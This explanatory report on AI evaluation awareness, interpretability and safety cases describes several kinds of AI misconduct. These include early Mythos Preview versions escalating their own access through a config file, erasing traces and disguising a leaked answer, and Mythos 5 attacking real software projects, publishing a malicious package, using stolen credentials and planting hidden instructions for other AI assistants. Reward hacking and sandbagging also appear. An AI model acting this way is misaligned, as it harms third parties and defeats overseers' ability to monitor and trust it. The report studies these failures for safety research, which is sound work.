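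Random directions also do not control for the main confounder, which is that the chosen directions may themselves carry moral content. If tests mostly appeared alongside examples of good conduct in a model's training data, its direction for "this is a test" might partly represent "behave well". Subtracting it would then make the model behave worse even in a situation it had always treated as real. Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, because neither the prompts nor the text that activated the SAE features referred to good or bad behaviour. The financial-crimes tests provide slight further evidence against it. The model rarely mentioned testing there, and steering produced no harmful actions, whereas a general push towards wrongdoing might have produced some. However, the lack of harmful actions may only mean that those scenarios gave the model less incentive to misbehave.

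Steering with a direction can change more than its label describes. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering the open model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. Subtracting a "test" direction from Sonnet 4.5 might therefore also have weakened its tendency to please observers.

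A cleaner experiment needs a model whose behaviour in real use is already known. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes one built by Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda. The model writes type hints, which are notes in Python code about the kind of data a function handles, when it is being evaluated but not when it is deployed. It treats any work for a certain fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. Steering it towards deployment reduced the type hints. Since type hints are morally neutral, misaligned content hidden in the steering direction cannot explain the change. This is good evidence that steering can recover a model's deployed behaviour, but it does not show that Anthropic's directions were free of misaligned content. A habit that researchers have tied to a known trigger may also be easier to switch off than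 one that arose in ordinary training.

Donnelly and colleagues trained their own model organism, based on Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, and not to mention that belief in any other way. Steering towards deployment, with a direction from the earlier study, cut the use of § from 5.0% to 0.2% on a set of harmful requests. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the use of § fell only from 99.7% to 90.6%. Steering can therefore leave most of the awareness in place when the signs of a test are obvious. Stating in the prompt that the model was not being evaluated reduced the use of § on MMLU to 0.1%. Developers can't count on this with other models, though, because a suspicious model may not believe the statement.

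The corrected harm rate of 8% to 9% would be too high if the steering direction also contained moral content, and too low if some awareness remained after steering. It is therefore not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real honeypot-like situations. The experiment does make the original 0% less reassuring, because that score seems to have depended partly on the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

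Donnelly and colleagues also found that the direction that steered their model best was useless for detecting when the model would write §. Its median AUROC over four sets of prompts was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. Evidently, pushing hard on a direction can change behaviour even if the model does not normally rely on that direction. Anthropic had checked for this by sampling 1,000 honeypot responses from an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, without steering. Among responses that did not mention testing, the natural activity of four SAE features predicted which were harmful only slightly better than chance.

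### Awareness that the model does not mention

A model can become better at recognising tests while mentioning them less often, so counting its remarks about testing can give the wrong idea of whether awareness is rising or falling. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when AISI asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified the evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%, as Donnelly and colleagues report.

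Asking the model afterwards has drawbacks too, because the question may lead it to piece together clues it had not used while answering, and a deceptive model could lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the tool that turns activations into text. They used 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of ability. From each transcript, they took 50 random tokens of the model's replies and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as aware if another AI model judged that at least one of its 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with this judge 97% of the time.

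By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Stated awareness exceeded 5% on only one evaluation, a blackmail scenario.

The 5% threshold is based on real traffic. The NLA measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% as a rough noise level. With only 50 transcripts, the true level could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so evaluations that scored just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

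The researchers could not directly check what Opus 4.6 believed, so they changed things that should affect its belief and checked whether the measure changed too. The comparison between evaluations and real traffic was one such check. They also steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness on six evaluations, and the measure rose or fell as expected on all six. The steering result is weaker evidence than it seems, because an NLA might describe whatever researchers add to an activation, even if the model would not have represented it on its own.

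For the remaining check, the researchers made the tests more realistic by having Claude rewrite the user's messages in 11 evaluations while keeping the tasks the same. One chemistry question originally gave a set of measurements and four lettered answers. In the new version, a user says they have just made a compound in the lab and asks for help working out which of four it is. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

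In the blackmail evaluation, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to have it replaced and that Kyle is having an affair. The NLA measure found less awareness of being tested than the model expressed openly. Sampling explains part of the gap. If a remark about testing takes up 1% of a long reply, 50 random tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. But even for tokens next to such a remark, the NLA's descriptions did not mention testing, so the NLA also missed something the model had written.

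The score depends on the number of tokens sampled, so a score of 20% does not mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance of being tested or recognises one test in five. If one description in a thousand refers to testing, spread at random, checking 50 tokens would flag 5% of transcripts and checking 200 would flag 18%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons. It is most trustworthy for comparing two versions of the same test, where most other things stay equal. Rankings of different tests are less certain, as the blackmail result illustrates.

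A high rank also doesn't mean that awareness has distorted the score. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, some NLA descriptions mentioned the benchmark by name. Recognising a programming exercise gives a model little reason to solve it differently, unlike recognising a blackmail test, which gives it an obvious reason to behave well. To find out whether awareness affects the score, a developer still has to change the awareness and see whether the behaviour changes.

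Other internal methods have done poorly where the right answer is known. Donnelly and colleagues used § as the answer key and tested ten probes, activation oracles, and the Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into the words it makes the model more likely to write. The best probe reached a median AUROC of 0.66, the best activation oracle 0.63, and the best version of the Jacobian Lens 0.72. On one of the four sets of prompts, all three were close to guessing. These figures are generous because the researchers picked the best versions after seeing the results. They did not test NLAs. Their model also used § mainly for exam-like questions and seldom for harmful requests, so the results are better evidence of how well these methods detect that a model recognises an exam than of how well they detect that it suspects a harmful request is a test.

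### Newer Claude models

Spoken awareness has varied from one Claude release to the next. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that it was significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use, although the effects on its behaviour were modest. Anthropic also found significant awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model did not always express. By September, spoken awareness in Mythos 5.1 was in line with previous models. Two months later, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said this made the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

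Evidence conflicted on whether Claude Opus 4.8 voiced more awareness of being evaluated than Opus 4.7. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, points out that Anthropic reported an increase, while data from Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, suggested a decrease. Anthropic thought the Petri result was wrong. An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's evaluation awareness.

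Anthropic also used an NLA on Mythos 5.1. An AI investigator read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early snapshot, and looked for places where the activations didn't match the text. In one simulated conversation lasting many months, a user had become heavily dependent on the model. The model declined to make the user's major decisions and kept suggesting friends, family and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the NLA described it as a "reward-model scoring example".

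In other transcripts, the model apparently believed that its environment was fake and that someone was testing whether it would take an unauthorised action, and it took the action anyway. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look better than it is, but it can also make a model look worse if the model takes risks because it thinks nothing is at stake. A developer cannot assume that removing the awareness will reveal worse behaviour. A model that takes such risks is still dangerous, because it might mistake a real computer system for a simulation. Anthropic now tests for this, and found that Mythos 5.1 was much less likely than Mythos 5 to cause harm after deciding that its situation was not real. The NLA findings do not show how common any of these behaviours are, because the transcripts were chosen for looking suspicious.

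### More realistic tests

The main black-box remedy is to write tests that the model is less likely to recognise, which outside testers can do without access to its internals. Anthropic took this as the main lesson of its Sonnet 4.5 results. It was already filtering out some of its automated auditor's least plausible requests, and without the filter the model's awareness scores were about 25% higher. If the model does not recognise a test, its behaviour needs no correction, which avoids doubts about what a steering direction contains.

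Realism is hard to achieve, however. In September 2026 Anthropic still listed it among the blind spots of its automated audit, because simulated events may not unfold as real ones would and small flaws in a simulated computer can reveal the test to the model. Anthropic starts some tests from real sessions, but sparingly, because too many would limit the audit to a few situations and a session written by one model looks unfamiliar to another. Some of the most important situations are also inherently strange. An AI system that learns of an affair just as it is about to be replaced has good reason to suspect a test, however carefully the emails are written.

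Internal methods can help developers rewrite tests. An NLA can suggest which tests a model recognises and whether a new version has fixed the problem, even if the model no longer mentions being tested. As with any detector that guides changes, developers would need to keep a second measure separate from that process, such as asking the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested.

Steering is more useful for tests that nobody can make convincing, which a developer may otherwise have to abandon. Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three kinds of extreme scenario, including blackmail and attempted murder, because the model had often recognised them and probably had unspoken suspicions in the rest. Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned being tested in response to all 50 of its research-sabotage prompts, so discarding the recognised ones would have left nothing.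 When Anthropic steered the model, it sabotaged the work in at most a few of the 50 cases, while Sonnet 4 had done so in over 40% without any steering. Anthropic still had to run the behavioural test, because it could not tell from the directions alone whether the model would commit sabotage.

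## What internal evidence can establish in a decision to release a model

A developer deciding whether to release a model has test scores, audit reports and, increasingly, evidence from the model's internals. Internal evidence can help show that a model is misaligned, but researchers who find nothing wrong learn much less. Nanda drew this distinction in 2025, when he was more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out.

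Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of being deceptive, and that a search of its internals would find convincing evidence of deception in 20% of deceptive models and 0.1% of honest ones. If researchers find such evidence, the probability of deception rises from 10% to 96%. If they find nothing, it falls only to 8.2%. Finding nothing would lower the probability to 1% only if the search detected 91% of deceptive models, and to 0.1% only if it detected 99.1%.

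Evidence with so few false alarms is hard to get. An active deception feature is not enough. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, such features turned out to follow a misreported sum instead of causing it. Researchers usually have to confirm an internal finding by other means before it deserves this much weight.

### Six reasons to doubt a clean result

Nanda gave six reasons for not relying on interpretability to certify very advanced AI, and most of them also apply to today's models. He began with the tools' errors. SAEs leave part of each activation unexplained, and researchers can misread the features they find. In the auditing games, for example, an SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none that linked the chocolate to the model's hidden objective.

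Researchers also have difficulty measuring how often a search succeeds (20% in the example), because they need to test it on models they already know to be deceptive. Model organisms provide some, but if planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, the measured success rate will be too high.

Nanda's third reason is that models seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned habits. He guessed that important abilities, including deception, belong to the clean part. Anthropic found something like the long tail when it studied misconduct by Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. Researchers cut transcripts off just before a bad action, then had versions of the model from before and after its final stages of training continue them. The later version more often cheated on tasks and did more than the user wanted.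 The researchers struggled to trace the change to particular features, partly because the same feature could affect behaviour differently at different points in training. In some cases, a simple search of the training data for telltale commands worked better. Anthropic suspected that at least some of the misconduct came from examples that had rewarded very similar actions, rather than from a general mechanism. A search for one "recklessness" circuit would miss habits learned this way. The study provides less evidence about planned deception, so Nanda's guess about that remains open.

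It is also hard to show that a model lacks a particular mechanism. Nanda asked whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could say that it contained no machinery for deception. None of these would be enough, because the machinery could be in the part they had not understood. Behavioural tests have the same weakness. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed instance, but this does not show that the models would never do it.

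Scale has become a weaker objection since he wrote. In 2025 most of the best results came from toy models or outdated ones, but Anthropic now applies its tools to its newest models before release. AI systems do much of the work, as Nanda expected, and their errors add to those of the tools. The tools still cover only part of a model. The SAE that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview read a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through.

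Finally, a capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that interpretability tools give misleading results. Nanda thought this was probably harder than faking outputs, but possible. Training a model against a detector makes it more likely. Anthropic says it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, although it sometimes fixed training problems it had found by using the features. A clean result cannot rule out this kind of deception, because a model that successfully hid its aims would produce the same result.

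### What Anthropic found inside Mythos Preview

The system card for Mythos Preview spends about 30 pages on the model's internals, roughly a third of its alignment assessment. As part of this work, researchers monitored the model during training. They chose concepts in advance, such as deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (scoring well by means the task's designers did not intend), and identified SAE features for them. They regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then read the most worrying ones. This procedure is good at finding suspicious transcripts, but it does not measure how common misconduct is.

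In one flagged transcript, internal evidence raised a concern about training that the task's result could not have raised. The task required the model to delete some files, but a bug in the training environment had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. This was a valid solution and would have passed an ordinary test. But while the model considered it, a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong could teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

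Anthropic also examined two cases in which early versions of the model, while working for Anthropic staff, covered up what they had done. In one, the model lacked permission to edit certain files. It got round this by adding code to a configuration file, knowing that the code would run with more access than the model itself had been given. It designed the code to erase itself afterwards. The model wrote in a code comment that this was to keep later file comparisons clean, but features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and a text description of the activations called the step a "cleanup to avoid detection". Such descriptions can include invented details, so it matters that the features also indicated concealment, although both tools read the same model's activations.

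In the other case, the instructions told the model not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and submitted it without saying so. It also widened the margin of error around the answer to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests it first saw the answer by accident. The deception was visible without interpretability tools, because the model had written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

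The card also covers training transcripts in which the model seemed aware of an automatic grader but didn't mention it. An outside analysis by Failure-First cites a false marker of compliance, "No_macro_used=True", as an example. A reader could catch a false statement like this by checking the work. Internal evidence is more useful for judging whether the model made a mistake or wrote the marker to satisfy a grader.

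An auditor who sees that a feature is active cannot tell from that alone whether it makes an action more or less likely. In one session, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active when the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials it had not been given. When researchers suppressed the feature, the model searched for credentials less often because it did not think of the method. When they strongly amplified it, the model also searched less often, because it recognised the danger and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misconduct more likely before refusals took over.

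Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far by essentially every available measure. It rated the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models, since rare bad actions are more dangerous in a more capable model. It had not seen the cover-ups in the final version. It withheld the model from general release because of the model's hacking ability, not because of anything the internal analysis had found. A criticism printed in Zvi's *Claude Mythos* is that Anthropic had evidence only of high scores on its alignment benchmarks, since interpretability cannot yet identify a model's goals. The white-box section does not answer this criticism, because it explains particular actions and none of its methods yields a list of the model's goals.

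The timing of the review also limited the evidence. Before letting its staff use the model widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, the first time it had done so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. By then the company was already using the model, and internal use of a model this capable is a form of release.

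### How much internal evidence counts

In June 2026 Anthropic reported a more general finding about Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share an underlying model. The model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This makes ignorance a less likely explanation, so telling the model that an action is forbidden may not be enough to stop it. The steering experiments on Mythos Preview offer some encouragement, because they suggest that a stronger sense of danger can lead a model to refuse.

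Anthropic still released the model, as Mythos 5 to selected partners and as Fable 5 to the public. In behavioural tests, it was about as well aligned as Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly less well aligned than Mythos Preview. The internal evidence helped explain a fault that was already visible in the model's behaviour. The fault's consequences and frequency seem to have mattered more to the decision than whether the model recognised it as wrong.

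Other developers also rely on behavioural evidence. Zvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested the model in simulated hacking exercises. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. This purely behavioural test produced a clear warning. Google DeepMind runs probes on Gemini to detect misuse, but its best-known investigation of a suspected drive for self-preservation needed only changes to the prompt.

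None of this gives a formula for weighing one kind of evidence against another. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* tentatively agrees with Anthropic's latest rating of misalignment risk as low, but describes the company's marginal risk assessments as "vibes", because it gathers a lot of data and then judges whether the new model has crossed a threshold. Internal findings are only one input to that judgement, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether they have ever changed it.

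### The incidents that earlier assessments missed

In July 2026, Mythos 5 behaved much worse than the June card had described. In nine of 43 runs of a capture-the-flag challenge set by AISI, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The challenge was a hacking exercise in which the player has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and had tested the model without the usual cyber safeguards.

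*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the most serious run. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

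Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated characters. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped it. They edited the summary the model used to track its work, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue while another AI system simulated the internet. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would do harm. After about four additions, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%.

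Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

Anthropic had by then analysed incidents from its own testing, in which a contractor's misconfigured exercises gave Claude models access to the real internet. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release auditing had given it no warning of misalignment this severe.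 It had never tested a hacking exercise that contained signs of being both simulated and real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

The June assessment had therefore identified the right kind of fault, recklessness in pursuit of a task, but had missed how severe it could be. It missed this because of which situations were tested, a weakness that internal tools share with behavioural tests.

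### When the text and the internals disagree

Anthropic also had to resolve conflicting evidence from the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, but of the 234 actions in which it explicitly referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) came with an NLA description suggesting that the environment was real. For example, when the model entered a test card number at what it called a simulated checkout, the NLA described a real payment page.

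A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, slightly more than the 8.2% in comparable text. The NLA figure would be more informative if it could be compared with the rate from an exercise that really was simulated.

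Anthropic also asked the model follow-up questions and applied the NLA to answers in which the model said that its actions were harmless and its surroundings simulated. In 103 of 2,430 such answers (4%), the NLA's descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the NLA may only have described the text. Anthropic called the internal results inconclusive on their own, and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It said that in practice it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

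Experiments that changed the transcript gave firmer results. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions, so the context had evidently biased its reading. Adding signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge it, but did not significantly change what it did. When told unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, the model did not upload the package by its original route, but in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to upload it.

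A reminder to stay within the task's scope also worked less well after the model had taken more turns. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. A developer can act on these results without knowing whether the model sincerely believed in the simulation. That question still matters for predicting other failures, since a model that deceives itself in long tasks needs different training from one that knowingly misleads its overseers.

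Internal evidence could be most useful here as a monitor. Anthropic found that its new monitors based on written reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A detector that picked up signs in the activations that the situation was real might catch what those monitors miss, which would give it a low conditional miss rate. Nobody has yet shown that such a detector would work with an acceptable number of false alarms. It would also compete with simpler safeguards. Anthropic says that its new live blocking monitors reliably catch these behaviours and that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

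### Outside checks

Anthropic's first account of its own incidents, in July, shows why outsiders should check such judgements. It attributed the attacks mainly to operational failures and to Claude's belief that its targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

The company has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gets wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and may question employees, who are free to share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their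 reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

Written reasoning is easier to recheck than internal evidence. Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI incident, so anyone can read what Mythos 5 wrote and dispute the interpretation. To recompute the NLA results, outsiders would need the model's activations, which they can get only through Anthropic. An assessor with transcripts and interviews but no access to the model has to take the internal findings largely on trust.

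In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, outside organisations that work within the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Goodfire, a start-up that specialises in interpretability, could review OpenAI's internal evidence if its agreed scope includes the models and tools that matter for a release.

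Outside review of the overall risk judgement is less consistent. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board, could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 report on catastrophic risk but did not. According to his *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR later questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

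### Internal evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. For example, a developer might claim that a model will not sabotage research when staff use it as a coding agent. The evidence might be 1,000 tests without sabotage. The argument has to explain why the tests predict behaviour in real use, and it fails if the model recognised them as tests.

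Internal evidence can strengthen or undermine that connecting argument even when it reveals little about the claim itself. One way to check the argument is to steer against the model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its case on misalignment as numbered claims. Evidence from the model's internals can support some of these claims much more than others, as the table shows.

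| Claim in Anthropic's report | What internal evidence can add |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities | A warning, as when probes gave the sandbagging model Cedar raised scores; a clean result adds little |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Evidence on whether a known fault is a mistake, recklessness or concealment; its frequency has to come from behaviour |
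| 3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | Some support from a clean result, because every transcript gives the tools a chance to find it |
| 4. Expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low | Very little, unless testers run the model in those contexts |
| 5 and 6. Safeguards are likely, or somewhat likely, to prevent catastrophic harm | The measured performance of probes that serve as monitors |
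| 7. The developer has considered the relevant threats well enough | Almost nothing |
| 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Some support, because auditing experiments mostly use flaws that someone planted |

A clean result gives the most support to Claim 3. Suppose a model pursued a hidden goal in everything it did, and each transcript had an independent 0.1% chance of revealing the goal to an internal tool. A search of 5,000 transcripts would have a 99.3% chance of finding it. But if the tool has no feature for the goal, or the model has learned to disguise it, the chance is zero for every transcript, and searching more transcripts would not help.

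Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four arguments: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the training that these particular models received, and the alignment assessment. It rates severe hidden misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each argument alone, and as "very unlikely" based on all four together. The stronger combined rating depends on the arguments not failing at the same time. If the experience with earlier models relies on similar assessments of those models, a blind spot in the assessment methods would weaken both that argument and the alignment assessment.

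The July incidents fall between Claims 2 and 4. Anthropic already knew that Mythos 5 could be reckless, but not that an impossible hacking exercise would bring out such a severe form of it. The report covered events only up to 15 July, before Anthropic or AISI had disclosed any of the incidents. It listed as a limitation that some context-specific misalignment might be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expected. Anthropic has since added to its pre-release tests a misconfigured capture-the-flag task that has no permitted solution. Its researchers can now examine a model's activations during such a task before a release instead of after an incident.

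## Whether incomplete understanding is useful or only complete understanding

The auditors who traced Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies to faulty training data understood very little of the model as a whole. They needed only a few features and text descriptions to get an idea of where to look. Showing that a model has no hidden goals would require far more understanding. Researchers disagree about how much a partial explanation is worth and how its value grows as the explanation improves.

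On the gradual view, each advance in understanding makes some safety task easier, so a method that explains a tenth of a model is useful. On the threshold view, understanding is of little use until it is nearly complete, because the dangerous part of a model may be the last part anyone explains. Nanda has moved towards the gradual view. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, summarises the change as a move from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal".

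### The threshold argument

In a written debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued for the threshold view, that explanations need to be nearly complete to be useful. Nanda doubted this.

Their argument depends on a way of scoring explanations. A language model predicts the next token, and its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 means that it typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 7.0 means about 0.1%. To score an explanation of some part of the model, researchers compare three losses. The model loss is that of the unaltered model. For the ablated loss, they replace the part's output with a constant, usually its average. For the explained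 loss, they replace the output with whatever the explanation predicts, for example by running a short program that follows it. The score is then:

*fraction of performance explained = (ablated loss − explained loss) ÷ (ablated loss − model loss)*

An explanation scores 0 if it does no better than the constant, and 1 if it leaves the model working as well as before. Suppose researchers try to explain a whole model, and the ablated loss is 7.0, the explained loss 2.1 and the model loss 2.0. The explanation scores (7.0 − 2.1) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0), or 0.98.

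This sounds more complete than it is, because the score is measured against an ablated model that has lost even basic grammar. Regaining the grammar accounts for much of the score, and a small, harmless model knows grammar too. Greenblatt and Shlegeris pointed out that by this measure GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, is most of the way to GPT-4. Greenblatt roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 scoring below 98% would perform only as well as GPT-3.5, its weaker predecessor, so he put the necessary score at about 99%. If only the stronger model can scheme, a 98% explanation might cover everything the two models share without covering anything that makes the stronger one dangerous.

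Greenblatt preferred to measure an explanation by how much training compute it would take to produce a model with the same loss. If every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.1, the explanation with a loss of 2.1 is only as good as a model trained with a tenth of the compute, although it scores 98% on the usual measure. Bushnaq (2024) made this comparison for SAEs in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. Replacing the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Nanda replied that the right conversion is hard to find and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

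Explanations of single components scored much lower than 98%. An induction head is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. Participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* said that replacing such a head with a program that does exactly this would score about 10% to 20%. Nanda's best example was a component of GPT-2 Small that makes the model less likely to repeat words. A loose description of what it does scored 77%, but a more specific one scored 30% to 40%.

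Nanda suspected that some of the missing performance was due to clumsy ablation. Replacing one component's output can put the rest of the model into a state it never normally enters, which may raise the loss even if the explanation is right. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought it more likely that the explanations were wrong in some important way.

Nanda also replied that understanding the gist of a mechanism may be enough. He expected most of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to come from a few crucial places where only the stronger model gets the answer right. An average loss gap of 0.1 per token adds up to 100 over 1,000 tokens. The stronger model might do slightly better on every token, or it might do better by 5 on just 20 of them, for example by raising the probability of the right token from 0.5% to 74%. If the gap is concentrated in those 20 tokens, researchers could study them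 and learn what is new in the stronger model without explaining the other 980.

The threshold argument does not refute this, because a 98% score is compatible with either case. Greenblatt accepted that an incomplete explanation might include some of what was special about GPT-4, but objected that nobody could tell this from the score. The obvious remedy is to score explanations on tasks that the weaker model cannot do. The participants discussed requiring an explanation to account for 80% of the gap between a small model and a large one on such tasks, but Greenblatt and Shlegeris expected any attempt to fail, and Nanda was not very hopeful either.

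### Finding one fault and ruling out all of them

Specifying what an explanation is for resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose a model's mechanism for deception has ten parts, scattered at random among thousands of others, and researchers understand some share of all the parts. Their chance of recognising the mechanism depends on how many of the ten they need to understand.

| Share of the model understood | Chance of recognition if any one of the ten parts is enough | If one particular part is needed | If all ten parts are needed |
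|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 10% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 90% | 35% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 99% |

If a model's machinery for deception has ten parts and understanding any one of them is enough to detect it, researchers who understand half of the model will almost certainly find it. If they need to understand all ten, understanding half of the model is almost useless, and their chances become good only well above 90%. The view that understanding becomes useful gradually and the view that it becomes useful only past a threshold could therefore both be right, about different mechanisms. These figures are optimistic if researchers understand the easy parts of the model first and the deception machinery is not among them.

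A developer looking for one fault can benefit from understanding any mechanism that happens to be easy to recognise, but ruling out every hidden goal requires covering the hard mechanisms too. Nanda agreed with Greenblatt and Shlegeris about this. He was pessimistic about listing a model's features to show that none is deceptive, which he thought would require finding something like 99.9% of them.

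Complete understanding might not be enough either. A full explanation could be a huge program whose steps each make sense but combine into a scheme that nobody foresaw. One of the sceptics therefore thought that even successful interpretability research was unlikely to justify cutting the estimated odds of deception by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction would still take a 10% chance of deception down to 1.1%, which is a large benefit if achievable. Another comment in the debate was that there is probably no single threshold of understanding, since the evidence for safety should strengthen as researchers explain more.

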